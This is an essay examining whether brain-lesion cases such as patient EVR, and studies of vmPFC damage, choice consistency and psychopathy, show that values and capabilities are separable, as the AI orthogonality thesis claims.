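# Whether clinical dissociations show that values and capabilities are separable

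## The claim under test and what evidence from patients could show

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, the makers of a very capable machine cannot assume that its intelligence will make it benevolent.

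Most arguments about the thesis concern imaginary machines, but medicine seems to offer evidence from real minds. Neurologists have described patients such as EVR, who kept superior test scores after frontal brain damage but could no longer run his own affairs. Psychiatrists study psychopathy, a lasting personality pattern of callousness, deceit and impulsiveness, in people of near-average intelligence. Both kinds of case seem to show that what people can do can be separated from what they care about.

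### The thesis and its human examples

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach could have as much of this skill as any philanthropist. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complex motives, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so it leaves open how hard a given combination would be to build.

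Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the fullest early defence, makes a still narrower claim. Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complex for any agent to use. He argued that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal, but expressly did not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely inside an agent over time. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, likewise interprets the thesis as the claim that at least one such agent exists in the space of possible designs, though particular designs may tie goals and intelligence together. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), point out that the thesis also does not imply that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated. It could be true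 even if clever people were kinder on average.

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong cites any patients. Bostrom mentions Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, but only to say that their brains are nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Armstrong comes closer to clinical evidence. He lists scientists whose ethics ran from the humanitarian (Darwin) through the vindictive (Newton) to the atrocious (Shirō Ishii, who led Japan's wartime biological weapons programme). He also surveys human types that include saints, serial killers, obsessive compulsives and people with split brains, but he cites no research on brain damage or psychopathy. He argues that if any human has ever had a goal, engineers able to build a human-level AI could probably build one with that goal.

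The clinical argument seems to appear mostly in informal debate. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues against taking the thesis for granted and reports hearing "smart psychopaths" raised as an objection. The blogger replies that clever people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, yet nobody concludes from this that a perfect reasoner could never settle the matter. That reply seems right as far as it goes. A human case can show what is possible at human levels of ability, but extending the conclusion to a superintelligence requires another argument.

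### Three conclusions people draw

Three different claims tend to travel together in this debate, and the clinical evidence bears on them very unequally.

The *possibility claim* is that a mind can combine high ability with unusual or callous values. One well-documented person with both would establish it within the human range. But as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns, showing that an unfriendly AI is possible does not show that one is likely.

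The *component claim* is that separate parts of a given mind carry its values and its abilities, so that one can change without the other. This does not follow from the possibility claim. Honest and crooked taxi drivers both exist, and they may know the streets equally well, but we can't infer from this that some change to an honest driver's brain would make him crooked and leave his knowledge of the streets intact. Writers on AI often overlook the difference between the two claims. *Orthogonality is expensive* quotes Beren Millidge, who describes the orthogonality thesis as the view that a system's goals can be cleanly separated from its core intelligence. That is the component claim, and it is much stronger than what Armstrong defended.

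Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, gives the component claim a precise criterion: two processes are separate modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. In one of his examples, an experiment by Osman and colleagues, a symbol's position told people which hand to use, and its type, letter or digit, told them whether to respond at all. Making the match between position and hand awkward slowed the choice of hand by about 121 milliseconds and the decision whether to respond by about 3 milliseconds. Making letters hard to tell from digits slowed the decision whether to respond by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by less than 3 milliseconds. For values and abilities, the equivalent would be one intervention that changes what a person wants but not their skills, and another that changes their skills but not what they want.

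The *generalization claim* is that a trained system's abilities can carry over to new situations while its intended values do not. The component claim does not imply this either. A satellite navigation device has a route-finder and a separate setting for avoiding toll roads, which the owner can change without affecting the route-finder, yet both may work perfectly in another country. Conversely, a dog that has learned not to take food from the table may take it once the family goes out. Its sense of smell works in both situations and its restraint in only one, whether or not the two depend on separate parts of its brain.

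The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* likens psychopathy to emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful conduct that appears in a language model after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The comparison with patients is imperfect when values fail to generalize, because a patient's brain has changed while the surroundings are much the same, whereas the trained system is in new surroundings and may not have changed at all.

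### How damage reveals parts

A *dissociation* is a pattern in which damage impairs one function and spares another. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses an example that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave in 1955. If patients with damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, have trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch, the temporal lobes could have a special role in vision. Teuber pointed out that the visual task might instead be the more vulnerable of the two, so that any damage would impair it first.

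A *double dissociation*, in which one patient loses A and keeps B while another loses B and keeps A, addresses that worry. If vision were merely more fragile than touch, damage elsewhere should not produce a person who loses touch and keeps vision. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the textbook example from language, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

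Neuropsychologists take such patterns as evidence about the parts of a mind because of three background assumptions, which Davies sets out: the mind consists of somewhat independent components, damage can remove or impair a component but doesn't add new ones, and healthy people all share the same basic layout. Given those assumptions, a pattern of loss can indicate which abilities depend on the same component. Davies treats this reasoning as inference to the best explanation, not proof, and *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that networks without separable components can also produce double dissociations. For values and intelligence, the missing half of the double dissociation would be a person whose intellect fails while their concern for others stays as it was.

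Many of the relevant injuries involve the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. Researchers associate it with social conduct and with *valuation*, the process of assigning worth to options and outcomes, which guides choice. People use valuation when they pick soup over salad and when they decide that a friend's trust matters more than a quick profit.

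An IQ test typically combines short tasks, such as defining words, repeating strings of digits, completing patterns and copying designs with blocks, and compares the total with the scores of other people of the same age, with the average set at 100. Some tasks draw on knowledge already learned, and others on *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems. In nearly all of them, the examiner sets the goal and there is a right answer, so the person taking the test doesn't have to decide which problem is worth solving. A normal score after an injury also doesn't establish that the patient's abilities are unchanged. A patient who scores 120 might have scored 135 before the injury, and as Sternberg says of experiments generally, failing to detect a change is poor evidence that nothing changed.

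### The argument and where it is open to attack

With these pieces in place, the argument from patients goes as follows.

1. Some people score normally or highly on intelligence tests although brain damage, medication or a lifelong condition has left them with unusual desires, judgment or concern for others.
2. What is unusual about them is their values. They do not merely lack some capacity that ordinary valuing requires.
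3. Their scores show that they have intelligence in the sense the thesis needs, which is skill at reaching goals.
4. So minds that combine high ability with unusual or callous values exist. (This is the possibility claim, from 1 to 3.)
5. When one function changes and another does not, the best explanation is that separate parts of the mind carry them.
6. So separate parts of the human mind carry values and abilities. (This is the component claim, from 1, 2, 3 and 5.)
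7. Trained AI systems have a similar division, and functions that damage can separate will also come apart when a system meets new situations.
8. So a trained system's abilities can carry over to new situations while its intended values do not. (This is the generalization claim.)

**Deficits are not alternative values.** This is an objection to premise 2. A man who has lost his sense of smell may eat spoiled meat without having come to like it. Similarly, a patient who neglects his family has perhaps lost whatever made their welfare matter to him, without gaining a new goal. A defender can answer that indifference is enough for the thesis. Bostrom's imagined machine, whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, is dangerous because it pursues that goal well and is indifferent to humans. This reply applies to the patient only if he still pursues something well. Armstrong offers a rough test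 for this, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A patient with new values should keep reaching some new outcome, whereas a patient with a deficit may not reach any consistent outcome.

One objection to premise 3 is that patients also lose practical competence, meaning success in running their own work, money, relationships and plans. Armstrong's criterion for intelligence is whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, which sounds much more like practical competence than like an IQ score. If a patient solves every puzzle in the clinic but then loses his job, savings and marriage, his intelligence in this sense may have fallen along with his values, in which case the two have not dissociated. But grading his competence depends on knowing what he wants. Losing a career is a failure if he still wants it and keeps wrecking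 it, but not if he lets it lapse because he no longer wants one. Judging premise 3 therefore requires first finding out what the patient now wants, which is already in dispute under premise 2.

**Judgment and valuation share tissue.** This is an objection to premise 5. If the same region both assigns worth to outcomes and helps a person judge what to do, damage there will disturb both, and intact test scores will show only that the tests make little use of that region. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that, in evolved minds generally, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built in from the start. I expect this objection to weaken the component claim a great deal and the possibility claim hardly at all, since a mind whose values and abilities are thoroughly mixed can still have unusual values.

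Unlike the other premises, premise 7 concerns how artificial systems work and what happens to them outside their training, so no clinical evidence can establish it.

### Three things "values" can mean

Premise 2 is also ambiguous. A person's values might be their *moral knowledge*, such as being able to say that theft is wrong and why. They might be *motivation*, such as the influence that a victim's loss has on what the person does. Or they might be *stable preferences*, a ranking of options that is internally consistent and changes little from week to week. Someone can have moral knowledge without the corresponding motivation, and a strong momentary desire is a motivation but not a stable preference.

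Philosophers disagree about whether moral knowledge can exist without motivation. Bostrom mentions David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, though he thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The opposite view, which Arbital calls universalist moral internalism, is that anyone who knows what is right must feel moved by it. A patient who can explain why cheating is wrong but feels no reluctance to cheat looks like a counterexample. The internalist can always reply that such a patient doesn't *truly* understand, but then has to explain what the patient is missing. People ordinarily seem to assume that moral knowledge and motivation go together. In nine studies with 3,895 participants in all, Myers and Everett found that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

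The clinical cases affect the three senses of "values" differently: moral knowledge, motivation and stable preferences. Damage to the vmPFC in adulthood raises doubts mainly about motivation and the stability of preferences, while damage in early childhood may prevent a person from acquiring moral knowledge at all. The debate about psychopathy is largely over whether people with the condition have moral knowledge without the motivation that usually goes with it. Some Parkinson's patients on medication develop strong new desires, which may or may not be stable preferences. The final goals in Bostrom's thesis require motivation and enough stability to guide action, but not moral knowledge, so a patient's ability to recite moral rules doesn't show that his goals are unchanged.

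## Patient EVR: high test scores and failed practical decisions after frontal damage

EVR was 35 and the comptroller of a home-building firm when his personality began to change and his doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes. The surgery to remove it left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Eslinger and Damásio published the case in 1985, and it has become the standard example of a brain injury that spares a person's intelligence but ruins his life.

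EVR went back to work after three months. Loring and Meador (2006) report in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* that he then quit his job to join a building partnership with a former colleague whom the firm had fired, and lost all his savings. Other employers hired him, then dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife of many years left him. He moved in with his parents, remarried and divorced again, and was later trying to persuade a third prospective wife to back a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home. On some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He refused to part with dead houseplants, five broken television sets and 15 cigarette lighters.

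Two years after the surgery, his verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ (from tasks such as puzzles and block designs) was 108, and his score on a standard memory scale was 140. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which many patients with frontal damage fail. In this test, the examiner keeps changing the sorting rule without warning and the patient has to work out the new one. One evaluator concluded that his problems were emotional and that psychotherapy could help, and others thought he was faking them. Eslinger and Damásio reported that the changes had remained stable for eight years. They saw no similar changes in comparison patients with damage higher up or on the outer side of the frontal lobes, so brain injury in general doesn't explain his decline. However, his test scores all date from after the operation, so they can't rule out that he was cleverer before it.

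Writers often present EVR as the modern counterpart of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his head in 1848. Gage's doctor reported that he became profane, impatient and unable to stick to a plan, but the record is thin. Loring and Meador point out that the doctor only hinted at these changes in his first report and published the details twenty years later, after Gage had died. Before then, a Harvard surgeon had examined Gage and pronounced him "quite recovered", and medical writers cited him as evidence that people can lose part of the frontal lobes without ill effect. Nobody measured Gage's intelligence, so his case can't show that the injury left it intact.

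Eslinger and Damásio called EVR's condition *acquired sociopathy*, meaning irresponsible or antisocial conduct that begins after brain damage in a previously normal adult. "Irresponsible" describes him much better than "antisocial", because his manners and temper remained appropriate and most of the harm he did was to himself. The condition is rare. In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) found only 85 cases in the literature up to 2018, along with reports of patients who had extensive frontal damage on both sides and never developed it.

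One patient even improved after losing frontal tissue. K.M., whom Loring and Meador also describe, fractured his skull at 16, developed epilepsy and became violent and destructive. When he was 27, a surgeon removed about a third of his frontal lobes by mass. His IQ rose from 83 to 94, perhaps partly because the second test was a different version, and his relatives later said he was his "old self". He joined the army, found work easily afterwards and managed his own money. The psychologist Donald Hebb, who studied him, concluded that diseased tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. K.M.'s conduct changed after the injury and again after the operation, but his measured intelligence did not fall, at least between the tests before and after surgery.

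### What EVR still knew about right and wrong

EVR seemed to have kept his moral knowledge. In the 1985 study, the examiners described a castaway who had killed and eaten a companion to survive, and a psychiatrist who refused to treat him for nightmares. EVR replied that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him.

Damásio tested this knowledge more systematically with Jeffrey Saver in 1991. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, a philosophical critique of Damásio's research, go through the five tests that they used:

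- *Options.* EVR had to think of ways out of a social difficulty, such as getting a friend to watch a different television programme. He suggested more than healthy people did, including taking turns and getting rid of the set.
- *Consequences.* He explained what he would take into account if, for example, a bank teller gave him too much money. He mentioned more consequences than healthy people did.
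- *Means and ends.* He described the steps by which someone might reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood, and his steps were more relevant than normal.
- *Predictions.* He chose which of three cartoon panels would come next in a social scene, and scored in the normal range.
- *Moral reasoning.* He resolved moral dilemmas and defended his answers as well as a typical adult.

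Only the last test required him to decide anything. Saver and Damásio noted that he was reluctant to choose and needed prompting, and took this as a sign that his problem lay in choosing. Linquist and Bartol reply that nobody measured the hesitation, and that the 1985 paper had described him answering such questions without hesitating. EVR himself seems to have noticed a difficulty. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

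In contrast to EVR's high scores, a larger study found that patients with vmPFC damage did poorly on some social tests. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with vmPFC damage, 9 with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people on cartoon and picture tests with a maximum score of 37. Healthy people averaged 24.6, and patients with vmPFC damage on both sides averaged 17.8. The vmPFC patients had trouble matching drawings of faces and gestures that expressed the same feeling, and supplying the missing panel in a story about people interacting. They did not differ significantly from healthy people at predicting what would happen next.

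EVR had taken only the prediction test from the set, so the two findings are compatible, and he might have failed the other tests. This matters for the objection that patients have deficits rather than different values. Someone who can explain why it is wrong to humiliate a friend, but can't see from the friend's face that it is happening, may behave callously without having stopped caring. EVR's results show that he could reason about social situations described to him in words, but not that he could recognise those situations as they arose.

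### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damásio's group wanted a laboratory task that EVR would fail. Antoine Bechara, who worked with Damásio, devised one in which the player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to make as much as possible. The task works like this:

1. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from decks C and D pays $50.
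2. Some cards also carry a loss. In every ten cards, the losses come to $1,250 in decks A and B but only $250 in decks C and D.
3. Ten cards from A or B therefore cost the player $250 overall, and ten from C or D earn $250.
4. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance. Someone who drew only from A and B would finish $500 in debt, and someone who drew only from C and D would finish with $4,500.

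Healthy players tend to start with the decks that pay $100, then move to the others as the losses mount. In the first study, published in 1994, patients with vmPFC damage kept drawing more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. Later versions also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck. The patients reacted after wins and losses but not in anticipation of them.

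Damásio explained this with the *somatic marker hypothesis*. He proposed that when a choice turns out well or badly, the brain links the memory of it to the bodily reaction that followed. When a similar choice comes up, the reaction returns and biases the person for or against it. In his account, the vmPFC stores the link, so a patient without a vmPFC can list the pros and cons of a bad investment but feels no alarm about it. Such a patient would know the facts but lack the valuation, which is close to what the argument from patients requires.

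Bechara and his colleagues also held that the bodily signals guided healthy players before they knew which decks were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. The original experimenters had paused the game every so often and asked players to say everything they knew and felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such broad questions, especially things they are unsure of. When Maia and McClelland asked more specific questions, players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. If so, good play may not require unconscious signals, and patients could be losing for other reasons. For example, they may be slow to give up a deck that paid well at first. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that vmPFC patients have similar trouble in simpler tasks when the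 rewarded option changes.

Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis, which differ in whether the markers are necessary for decisions, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and at which stage of a decision they act.

The gambling task is an even worse guide to whether a patient cares about other people. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes J.S., an electrical engineer who became violent after a head injury damaged both frontal lobes and probably the left amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. He hit nurses without showing regret, and once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. Yet on a version of the task he drew only 24 of 100 cards from the two bad decks, fewer than the average of about 32 among prisoners without psychopathy. Another patient, C.L.A., drew 95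 cards from the bad decks and had severe problems with planning, but behaved normally towards other people. Poor performance on the task and a lack of concern for others can evidently occur separately.

### Whether the patients also became less capable

The objection from practical competence applies to EVR if he still wanted the things he kept failing to get, and there is some evidence that he did. He kept looking for work, starting businesses and getting married, which suggests that he still wanted an income and a wife. He also spent hours comparing restaurants by menu, seating and atmosphere, and drove to each one to see how busy it was, but still couldn't choose. It's hard to think of a goal this served. The most plausible reading is that he wanted roughly what he had wanted before and had become much worse at getting it.

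Group studies have found similar problems in patients with vmPFC damage. Schneider and Koenigs review several that used less structured tasks than the usual tests. Patients running a list of errands in a shopping centre worked inefficiently and broke rules. They also had trouble producing a workable plan to save money. In a simulated apartment search, they came up with fewer feasible choices than healthy people, despite taking longer. Because the experimenter set the goal in each task, the failures are hard to attribute to patients having adopted a different goal. The extra time they spent on the apartment search is also evidence against a lack of effort.

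A related objection is that standard IQ tests miss a loss of fluid intelligence. In 1995, John Duncan, Paul Burgess and Hazel Emslie based this argument on patients with frontal damage who kept high scores on the standard Wechsler test but did much worse on a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Vocabulary and other knowledge from before the injury can keep a patient's Wechsler total high. Similarly, newer and more demanding tests of rule-switching and self-control revealed problems that conventional tests had largely missed in C.D., a man who suffered vmPFC damage at 26.

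A normal IQ score can be misleading, as it was for J.S. His verbal and performance IQs were 98 and 92, close to average, but a reading test that estimates a patient's earlier ability put his former IQ at 123. He had apparently lost about 25 to 30 points, as well as his concern for others. He did somewhat better on abstract pattern puzzles, scoring between the 50th and 75th percentiles, but this was still below what an IQ of 123 would predict. C.L.A. had lost about 20 points of verbal IQ without becoming violent, so a fall of that size is not enough to make a person callous.

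The argument from fluid intelligence is weaker for EVR. His performance IQ of 108 was 12 points below his verbal IQ, but it was still above average, and many healthy people have a gap of that size. He also coped easily with the changing rules of the card-sorting test. The simplest explanation is that he could still solve problems well when someone else set them but couldn't organise his life around problems of his own.

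### Could the failures come from motivation?

Linquist and Bartol reply to the practical-competence objection by dividing a decision into five stages: noticing that a decision is needed, generating options, thinking about their consequences and relevance, evaluating them, and acting on the choice. People usually mean the three middle stages when they talk about reasoning, and EVR did well on tests of those stages. Linquist and Bartol therefore locate his problem at the first stage or the last.

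In their 1985 paper, Eslinger and Damásio wrote that EVR "was not spontaneously motivated for action" and seemed to forget his short- and medium-term goals. When he woke, he had no apparent inclination to wash, eat or go to work. Later accounts tend to leave these observations out. If a loss of motivation was the underlying cause of his difficulties, his skill at planning and prediction might have remained intact.

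This reply defends EVR's intelligence but somewhat weakens the larger argument. A man who stays in bed because nothing prompts him to get up has lost motivation without gaining a new goal, as the deficit objection claims. EVR's attachment to his broken televisions comes closer than anything else in his history to passing Armstrong's test of reaching similar outcomes from different starting points, but it is hardly a new set of values. Schneider and Koenigs also report that patients with vmPFC damage choose less consistently between foods, colours and famous people, so these patients may not always have stable preferences.

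The reply also doesn't fit all the evidence. Players in the gambling task are told when to choose, so they are unlikely to miss that a decision is needed. The patients also act on their choices, and those choices are bad.

A more direct challenge to the competence objection comes from a patient who made *better* decisions than healthy people. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes MJ, a 59-year-old man with vmPFC damage on both sides from a head injury 29 years earlier. On each trial he chose one of two coloured squares and bet money on his choice. Each square had either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning. These chances changed independently about every 12 trials, so both squares could be good bets at once, or neither.

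MJ won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy participants, who averaged about £14. He won more because he bet high when his square was likely to pay, not because he won significantly more often. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, even when they had switched squares, and MJ did this much less. Sixteen patients with damage on one side were also less influenced by their previous bets, but they bet more overall and won only about £8 on average. Being less influenced by previous bets therefore did not by itself increase winnings, and the evidence for exceptionally good decisions is limited to MJ's results in this one game.

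After his injury, MJ went back to a fairly demanding job and kept it without difficulty. His motivation was normal. Manohar and colleagues write that he seemed to have reduced empathy, and he sometimes lost his temper for up to an hour over very little, then wondered why his partner was upset. Damage to the vmPFC on both sides evidently doesn't always destroy practical competence, and it can leave a person less concerned about others but still able to manage his own affairs. Even so, MJ could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, much like EVR.

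### Knowing that an act is wrong without being moved

Philosophers have used patients like EVR to test internalism, the view that moral judgment always brings some motivation to act on it. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that acquired sociopathy is a counterexample. The patients learned right from wrong before their injuries, and they still answer moral questions as other people do. But they act against their answers and show little guilt. If their answers express real moral judgments, such judgments can occur without motivation.

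Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine questioned whether the patients make the relevant judgments at all. Saying that a character in a story ought to return some money is different from thinking "I ought to give this back" while holding the money. Internalism is most plausible for the second kind of judgment, but the evidence that patients make sound moral judgments comes mostly from the first kind.

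Several findings favour Kennett and Fine. Eslinger and Damásio said that EVR could recall normal patterns of social behaviour when asked about them, but that real situations failed to evoke them. In an experiment that Linquist and Bartol describe, vmPFC patients showed no skin response when they looked at disturbing pictures in silence, but responded like healthy people when they had to say what was in the pictures. Evidently they could still react when something directed their attention to the content. A patient may therefore wrong somebody because it does not occur to him at the time that what he is doing is wrong. To support Roskies, researchers would need to observe a patient who sincerely judges that he should not do what he is about to do and feels no reluctance.

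Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, raises a different problem, which is that the patients neglect their own interests at least as badly as other people's. EVR lost his own savings, and the gambling task measures only whether players look after their own money. Jasser concludes that these patients do not specifically lack moral motivation, because their difficulty extends to norms of every kind, including prudence. She proposes that internalists restate their view in terms of what a person judges that they ought to do, all things considered.

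The restatement may not save internalism. If EVR judged that, all things considered, he ought to go to work, but felt no inclination to go, he would also be a counterexample to the broader view. For the argument about intelligence and goals, however, Jasser's observation is more damaging. A ruthless agent still has to pursue its own goal prudently, by keeping its resources, finishing what it starts and avoiding risks that would defeat its purpose. An injury that removes prudence along with morality doesn't turn a decent person into an effective villain, because it removes much of what an effective villain needs.

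EVR's case therefore only weakly supports the possibility claim. He scored high on tests, but he couldn't put his ability to much use, and his values were not clearly callous or even clearly different. J.S. was callous, but his intelligence had apparently fallen a long way. MJ is better evidence than either, because he kept his job and seems to have lost some empathy, although the change was fairly mild.

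The case supports a limited version of the component claim. Performance on structured tests, including tests of moral reasoning, can survive damage that ruins a person's conduct, so the two must depend on at least partly different processes. But the case does not show that values and abilities have separate parts, since the damage seems to have impaired both EVR's motivation and his ability to run his own life.

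EVR's case provides no evidence for the generalization claim. He behaved sensibly in the clinic and foolishly outside it, but he had managed ordinary life well for years before the tumour, so it was not a new situation for him.

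## Choice-consistency tests: are values missing, unstable or different after frontal damage?

The orthogonality thesis is about agents that pursue unusual goals competently. EVR's indecision over restaurants and his listless mornings don't suggest that he had acquired a new goal. If frontal damage only removes people's goals, or makes them unstable from one day to the next, patients like EVR are not evidence for the thesis.

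A life history rarely shows whether frontal damage has left a patient's values missing, unstable or different, because people don't face the same business decision repeatedly. Small choices are easier to study because they can be repeated. Suppose a patient repeatedly chooses between pairs of snacks drawn from chocolate, nuts and crisps. His choices should depend on what the injury did to his values.

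- *Missing values.* He has no ranking of the snacks. He might pick at random, taking chocolate over nuts about half the time. Or he might follow rules of thumb that don't add up to a ranking: chocolate over nuts because it is sweeter, nuts over crisps because they are healthier, and crisps over chocolate because the packet is bigger. He would then go round the same circle every time.
- *Unstable values.* He has a ranking whenever he chooses, but it shifts. He takes chocolate over nuts on most occasions and nuts on the others.
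- *Different values.* His ranking is as steady as anyone's, but it is not the one he had before the injury. He reliably takes nuts where he used to take chocolate.

Only the patient with different values is clearly the kind of agent the thesis describes. Extreme instability would be hard to tell apart from missing values, since someone whose ranking changes completely from minute to minute chooses almost at random.

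### Finding a ranking in someone's choices

Preferences are *transitive* if a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Intransitive preferences are self-defeating. A patient who prefers chocolate to nuts, crisps to chocolate and nuts to crisps might pay 10p for each swap. After three swaps, he would have his original nuts back and be 30p poorer.

Shoppers usually choose between whole baskets of goods at changing prices, and economists have a corresponding test for them, the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). It works like this:

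1. Record the prices and what the person bought on several occasions.
2. If the person bought basket X when basket Y would have cost no more, count X as "revealed preferred" to Y.
3. Extend this along chains. If X is revealed preferred to Y, and Y to Z, count X as revealed preferred to Z.
4. The choices violate GARP if X is revealed preferred to Y, but the person also once bought Y when X would have cost strictly less.

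For example, suppose Ann and Ben each have £12 a day to spend on apples and cartons of juice. The prices swap overnight.

| | Monday: apples £1, juice £2 | Tuesday: apples £2, juice £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 6 apples, 3 cartons | 3 apples, 6 cartons |
| Ben buys | 2 apples, 5 cartons | 5 apples, 2 cartons |

Ann passes the test. Each of her baskets would have cost £15 on the other day, more than the £12 she had to spend, so her choices don't show that she prefers either one. Her choices also maximise a simple formula, the number of apples multiplied by the number of cartons. Both baskets score 18, the highest score possible for £12 on either day.

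Ben fails the test. On Monday he could have bought his Tuesday basket for £9 and had £3 left, but he turned it down. On Tuesday he turned down his Monday basket, which would also have cost £9. No single ranking can put each basket above the other. Economists sometimes measure such a failure by the share of the budget the person would have to be wasting for the choices to make sense. For Ben, that share is a quarter.

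Ann's formula is a *utility function*, which gives each basket a number that is higher for baskets the person likes better. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits them, provided that the person always prefers more to less. Without that condition the result would be trivial, because a function that gives every basket the same score fits any choices. If Ben were maximizing a single function, his Monday basket would have to score both higher and lower than his Tuesday basket, which is impossible. Conversely, if the choices contain no such loops, the baskets can be put in order and given numbers to match. A person can pass without calculating anything, so Ann need not have multiplied apples by cartons.

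### Snacks, artworks and gambles

In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested whether 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and 26 comparison participants chose consistently between real foods. They excluded two of the patients and four of the comparison participants. The patients were more likely to violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The researchers concluded that the vmPFC is critical for choosing what one values most.

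Ben's purchases may not mean that his values are missing. He may have most wanted juice on Monday and apples on Tuesday, and bought accordingly. GARP compares every choice with a single fixed ranking, so it counts a change of mind as an inconsistency. Ordinary households also fail the test if their purchases are tracked for long enough. In Swiss spending records from 1975 to 1989, the economist Mattei found violations in half of the households, and in every household with at least 60 months of records. People's tastes and circumstances presumably change over five years.

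Experimenters can distinguish changing preferences from intransitive ones only by offering the same choice many times. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 10 with frontal damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between pairs of artworks, brands of chocolate bar and monetary gambles. Each category had five items, which made ten possible pairs, and each pair appeared 15 times, usually over two sessions about a week apart.

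The analysis assumed that a person has some transitive ranking at every choice, but that the ranking can vary from one choice to the next. This puts a limit on how often the person can make certain choices. Whenever X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, X must also rank above Z. So if someone usually takes X over Y and usually takes Y over Z, they must take X over Z fairly often too. In symbols, where P(XY) is the proportion of times that the person takes X over Y:

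P(XY) + P(YZ) − P(XZ) ≤ 1

A patient who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which exceeds the limit. A patient who chooses the higher-ranked item in each pair 70% of the time scores 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7, which is within it.

The vmPFC patients did not significantly break the limits in any of their 39 tests. Healthy people failed 5 of their 60 tests, and patients with other frontal damage failed 1 of 30. The limits are fairly demanding, since only about 5% of all possible sets of choice percentages satisfy them.

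The vmPFC patients did choose less consistently. On a separate set of pairs that each appeared only once, about 9.9% of their choices contradicted their own overall ranking, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model in which evidence for one item or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until there is enough for a decision. The fluctuations were larger in the vmPFC patients than in either comparison group, but the evidence built up at about the normal rate.

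These results make the two studies easy to reconcile. If the patients rank foods much as other people do but change their minds more often, they will violate GARP more often and still pass a test that allows for changes of mind. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, had already suggested something similar after giving five preference tasks to 15 vmPFC patients, 8 patients with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. This explanation is still an inference, because nobody gave the patients in the 2011 study the same budgets fifteen times.

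Passing the 2022 test does not by itself rule out missing values, because a person who picked at random would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and pass easily. The individual results are more informative. One patient rejected the same artwork in favour of each of the other four between 93% and 100% of the time, which is far from random choice. Another chose the higher-ranked artwork only 53% to 73% of the time, depending on the pair, so it is hard to say whether that patient's preferences about art were very unstable or barely present.

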